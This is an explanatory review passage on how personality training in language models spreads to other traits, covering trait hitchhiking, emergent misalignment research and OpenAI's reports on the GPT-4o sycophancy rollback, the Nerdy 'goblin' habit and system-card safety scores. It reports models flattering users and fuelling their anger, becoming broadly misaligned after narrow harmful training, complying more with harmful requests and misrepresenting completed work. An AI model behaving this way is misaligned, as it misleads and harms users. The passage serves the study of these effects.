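Cheung and Yang favor the co-occurrence of warmth and compliance as the root cause. They argue that nothing in ordinary conversations requires the assistant to be warm while holding a limit, so warm replies are nearly always compliant. Refusals improved after paired training, which fits this explanation, but GPT-4o's instructions to refuse harmful requests could have produced the improvement directly.

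Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the idea a mathematical form, borrowed from the Price equation in evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If a response's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

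ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's replies are warm. It complies with borderline requests in 80% of warm replies and 40% of the others, or 60% overall. Training then makes 90% of its replies warm, so ω is 1.8 for warm replies and 0.2 for the rest. If nothing else changes, compliance rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The covariance of ω and compliance gives the same 16-point increase, even though the training didn't reward compliance.

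In a simulation with 8,192 possible responses, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only quality and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait was associated with it. The trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative. They also trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that included a hint from the user, rewarding only correct answers. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy.

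The equation holds for any training step, whatever caused the change, so the close match is limited evidence about the cause. The simulation is better evidence because it changed the association while keeping the reward fixed. A similar test for warmth would vary how often the warm replies in a dataset refuse or correct the user, while keeping their tone and the requests the same.

### Does the model infer a character?

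The idea of an inferred character comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappears when the training data presents the same code as material for a security course, so that it no longer suggests a malicious author.

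The false-fact experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues support the same conclusion. Models that had learned to assert a false fact became more misaligned the more they still represented the true one internally (a correlation of 0.96 across the facts, excluding one exception). Asserting the false fact while still representing the true one resembles lying, whereas a model that has absorbed the false fact is merely mistaken.

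Other evidence suggests that the characters exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data share. Removing these directions from the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from very early in a model's initial training could still steer the finished assistant. A shared set of directions is a kind of overlap, so the two explanations are partly compatible. Comparing warmth and compliance directly could miss such an overlap if both depend on a broader character.

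Other results don't fit the idea that the model takes on a single coherent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of narrow harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. But training on human-written documents related to those features did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did, so the form of the examples matters as well as the character they suggest. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that training may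 weaken a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

Hunter and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation on ordinary traits. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (the model before its developer trained it as an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which are newer than most of the personality-trained models in earlier studies. Training on just 50 examples of cooperation made all three comply with more harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, and made them less agreeable and less caring toward users. If the models had inferred a human-like character from cooperative replies, one would expect them to become kinder. Correlations between traits in people predicted the side effects of fine-tuning only modestly (0.32), and the researchers call the inferred-character explanation "directionally correct" but far from complete.

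A simpler forecast, which assumed that training for any trait would have the average side effects of training for the other traits, did better, with a correlation of 0.58. On Qwen3.5-9B, these shared side effects included fewer refusals and less care for the user, and they closely followed the difference between the model and its base version (0.88). Fine-tuning seems to undo some of the character the developer trained in, whichever trait the new examples show. Training on neutral examples shifted the same traits in the same direction, but by less. Refusals weakened by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for the average trait. Some of the effect that studies attribute to warmth or cooperation may therefore come from training on any pronounced trait, and a neutral control alone would not reveal this.

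## What developers have reported about assistants in public use

OpenAI has described two cases in which training for users' approval or for a chosen style changed its assistants in ways it didn't intend. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulses. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select.

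Developers' reports cover larger training runs than any of the experiments, and assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. But they seldom isolate the effect of a personality change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Most experiments measure a narrower problem, agreement with a false claim.

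OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, four days later. It said it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second account, published on May 2, OpenAI described a wider set of changes, including new ways of using feedback, new uses of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

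OpenAI trains its assistants with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning that uses several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

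A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of the main signal and user approval. A frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank reply gets the higher total, 0.82 to 0.72. With equal weights, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.70. The change in weights makes training favor flattery even though both signals are as accurate as before.

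Before the release, automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

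That A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test whether or not its answers were good.

By Sunday, April 27, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

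### What caused the change?

The rollback is weak evidence about personality training itself. The update was not aimed at a single trait, and any of its parts could have contributed to the sycophancy. For example, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither account gives sycophancy scores from before and after the update, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

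Finding the cause would require retraining the model with different parts of the update left out. Since the company suspects that the changes did harm only in combination, removing them one at a time might not be enough. Testing every combination of just the three named changes would take eight versions of the model.

The incident lends some support to one explanation of the Oxford warmth findings, that people rate pleasant answers above correct ones. OpenAI says that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses, though it gives no data. If so, a developer could make an assistant more sycophantic by training on that feedback, without choosing a personality trait to train.

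### Training against sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out a sycophantic reply, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

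Part of this improvement may come from the model learning what the scoring system rewards. The A/B figures are a partial check because they come from real conversations, but a similar system may have scored those conversations too.

The fast version was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and made 26% fewer factual errors per claim, but its resistance to jailbreaks differed by less than one percentage point in each of four categories. The two models differ in much more than their sycophancy training, so this comparison can't show whether that training also reduced factual errors.

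In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

Of the company's reports, this one is the most similar to the warmth experiments, because it compares a model before and after an update meant to change its warmth. Its result is only partly reassuring. The announcement gives no figures, so the test may have been too small to detect a modest rise in sycophancy. The company described the changes as subtle, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to write like a user's closest friend. Most of the harm they found was a general increase in factual errors, which a sycophancy test would not measure.

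### How the Nerdy style spread

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI planned to let users choose from several default personalities. One of these, Nerdy, used a system prompt that instructed the model to act as a playful mentor, be enthusiastic about science and not take itself too seriously. OpenAI also trained its models to follow the prompt, with a reward signal for nerdy style.

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The increase continued with later models. The Nerdy personality option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions each as ChatGPT's other responses.

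Those figures alone don't show that training was responsible, because the model is prompted to use playful language and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. To check the training, OpenAI compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

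The company then tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. The levels could still have been very different. For example, mentions might have tripled from 3% to 9% of responses with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors some responses that mention goblins, the model produces more of them, and the company then uses some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning. It found many responses mentioning goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5. The Nerdy personality was never available with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

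The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

This is better evidence of a side effect than the GPT-4o rollback, because the company compared responses to the same tasks and measured the habit with and without the prompt. The company doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward, so we don't know how much of the spread the reward caused. Goblins in metaphors are harmless, and nothing in its account suggests the Nerdy training affected honesty or refusals. But a less visible habit, such as agreeing too readily, could spread the same way. Developers would miss it if they tested a personality only while it was switched on, so they need to test the default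 assistant as well.

### Tone and safety in 2026 models

In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), the update focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow, with fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Such changes might affect sycophancy, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) includes no test of it.

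The card does report that the model handled sexual content and conversations about self-harm less safely than GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published two months later, gives figures for both models and for the versions before and after them. The table shows the percentage of replies to deliberately difficult prompts that followed OpenAI's policy, for four of the eight categories.

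| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm and sexual content but higher on hate and gore. If the more relaxed tone had weakened the model's safeguards in general, scores would probably have fallen in every category. The company doesn't attribute the lower scores to tone, and the update also changed how the model uses web searches.

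Tests with real users didn't show more undesirable responses about self-harm either, and OpenAI had not yet explained why this differed from the lower test score. The scores are somewhat unstable. In March OpenAI reported a small loss on graphic violence (later renamed gore), but the May figures show a gain.

On health questions, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 4.0 points higher than its predecessor on criteria that doctors might care about, such as whether a reply expresses doubt when the answer is uncertain. So a model can use fewer unnecessary caveats and still hedge more appropriately when it matters. However, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 10.1 points lower on asking for relevant details before referring someone to care.

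GPT-5.5 Instant makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI describes it as keeping ChatGPT's warmth and personality. This shows that a developer can improve accuracy in an assistant it considers warm, but the same model might have been even more accurate with a colder manner.

### Emotional reliance and the influence of users' opinions

OpenAI's recent system cards cover emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the assistant, in more depth than earlier ones. The company introduced a test for it in October 2025, and later versions of the test use long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies.

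OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of replies that followed policy on emotional reliance rose from 85.7% for GPT-5.1 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4, fell to 91.5% for GPT-5.5, then rose to 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further improvement on Sol, along with substantially fewer factual errors. These scores don't measure sycophancy, since an assistant could discourage users from depending on it and still agree with their mistakes.

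The GPT-5.6 card has no section on sycophancy, but two of its tests involve a user's opinion. In one, a patient suggests a diagnosis, and in the other, the user suggests an answer to a moral question. Both measure whether a second model can tell from the assistant's written reasoning that the suggestion influenced its answer. On the medical questions, the second model could tell more easily with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol more often mentioned the patient's suggestion when explaining its conclusion. On the moral questions, it was harder to tell with Sol. Unlike the Oxford team's work, these tests don't measure how often the influence leads the model to a wrong answer.

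### Comparing personalities on the same conversations

The safety tables in the GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 cards give one score for each model, with no breakdown by personality, and the GPT-5.3 Instant card has no such breakdown either. A user who selects a friendlier style can't tell from these scores whether that style makes the assistant less accurate or more sycophantic.

Outside researchers could run the released models with different personalities selected, but they can't find out what the personality training did. They would need a control model without that training, and the company describes its training data only in general terms. They also can't repeat the company's measurements on private conversations. All these reports come from one company, whose methods and products may not resemble those of other developers.

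OpenAI already has a method that could supply much of the missing comparison. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release, the company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final reply and had Sol write a new one. An automated system then checked the new replies for problems. By this measure, Sol concealed its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented its completed work about 30% less often. The company used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

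Developers could run the same conversations through one model under each of its personalities. The users and the weights would be the same each time, so any difference in false agreement or factual errors would come from the personality prompt. Developers could also test a version of the model trained without the personality rewards to see what the training had changed, including in the default assistant. This method replaces only the last reply, so they would also need longer conversations with real or simulated users to see how a warmer assistant affects what users say next.
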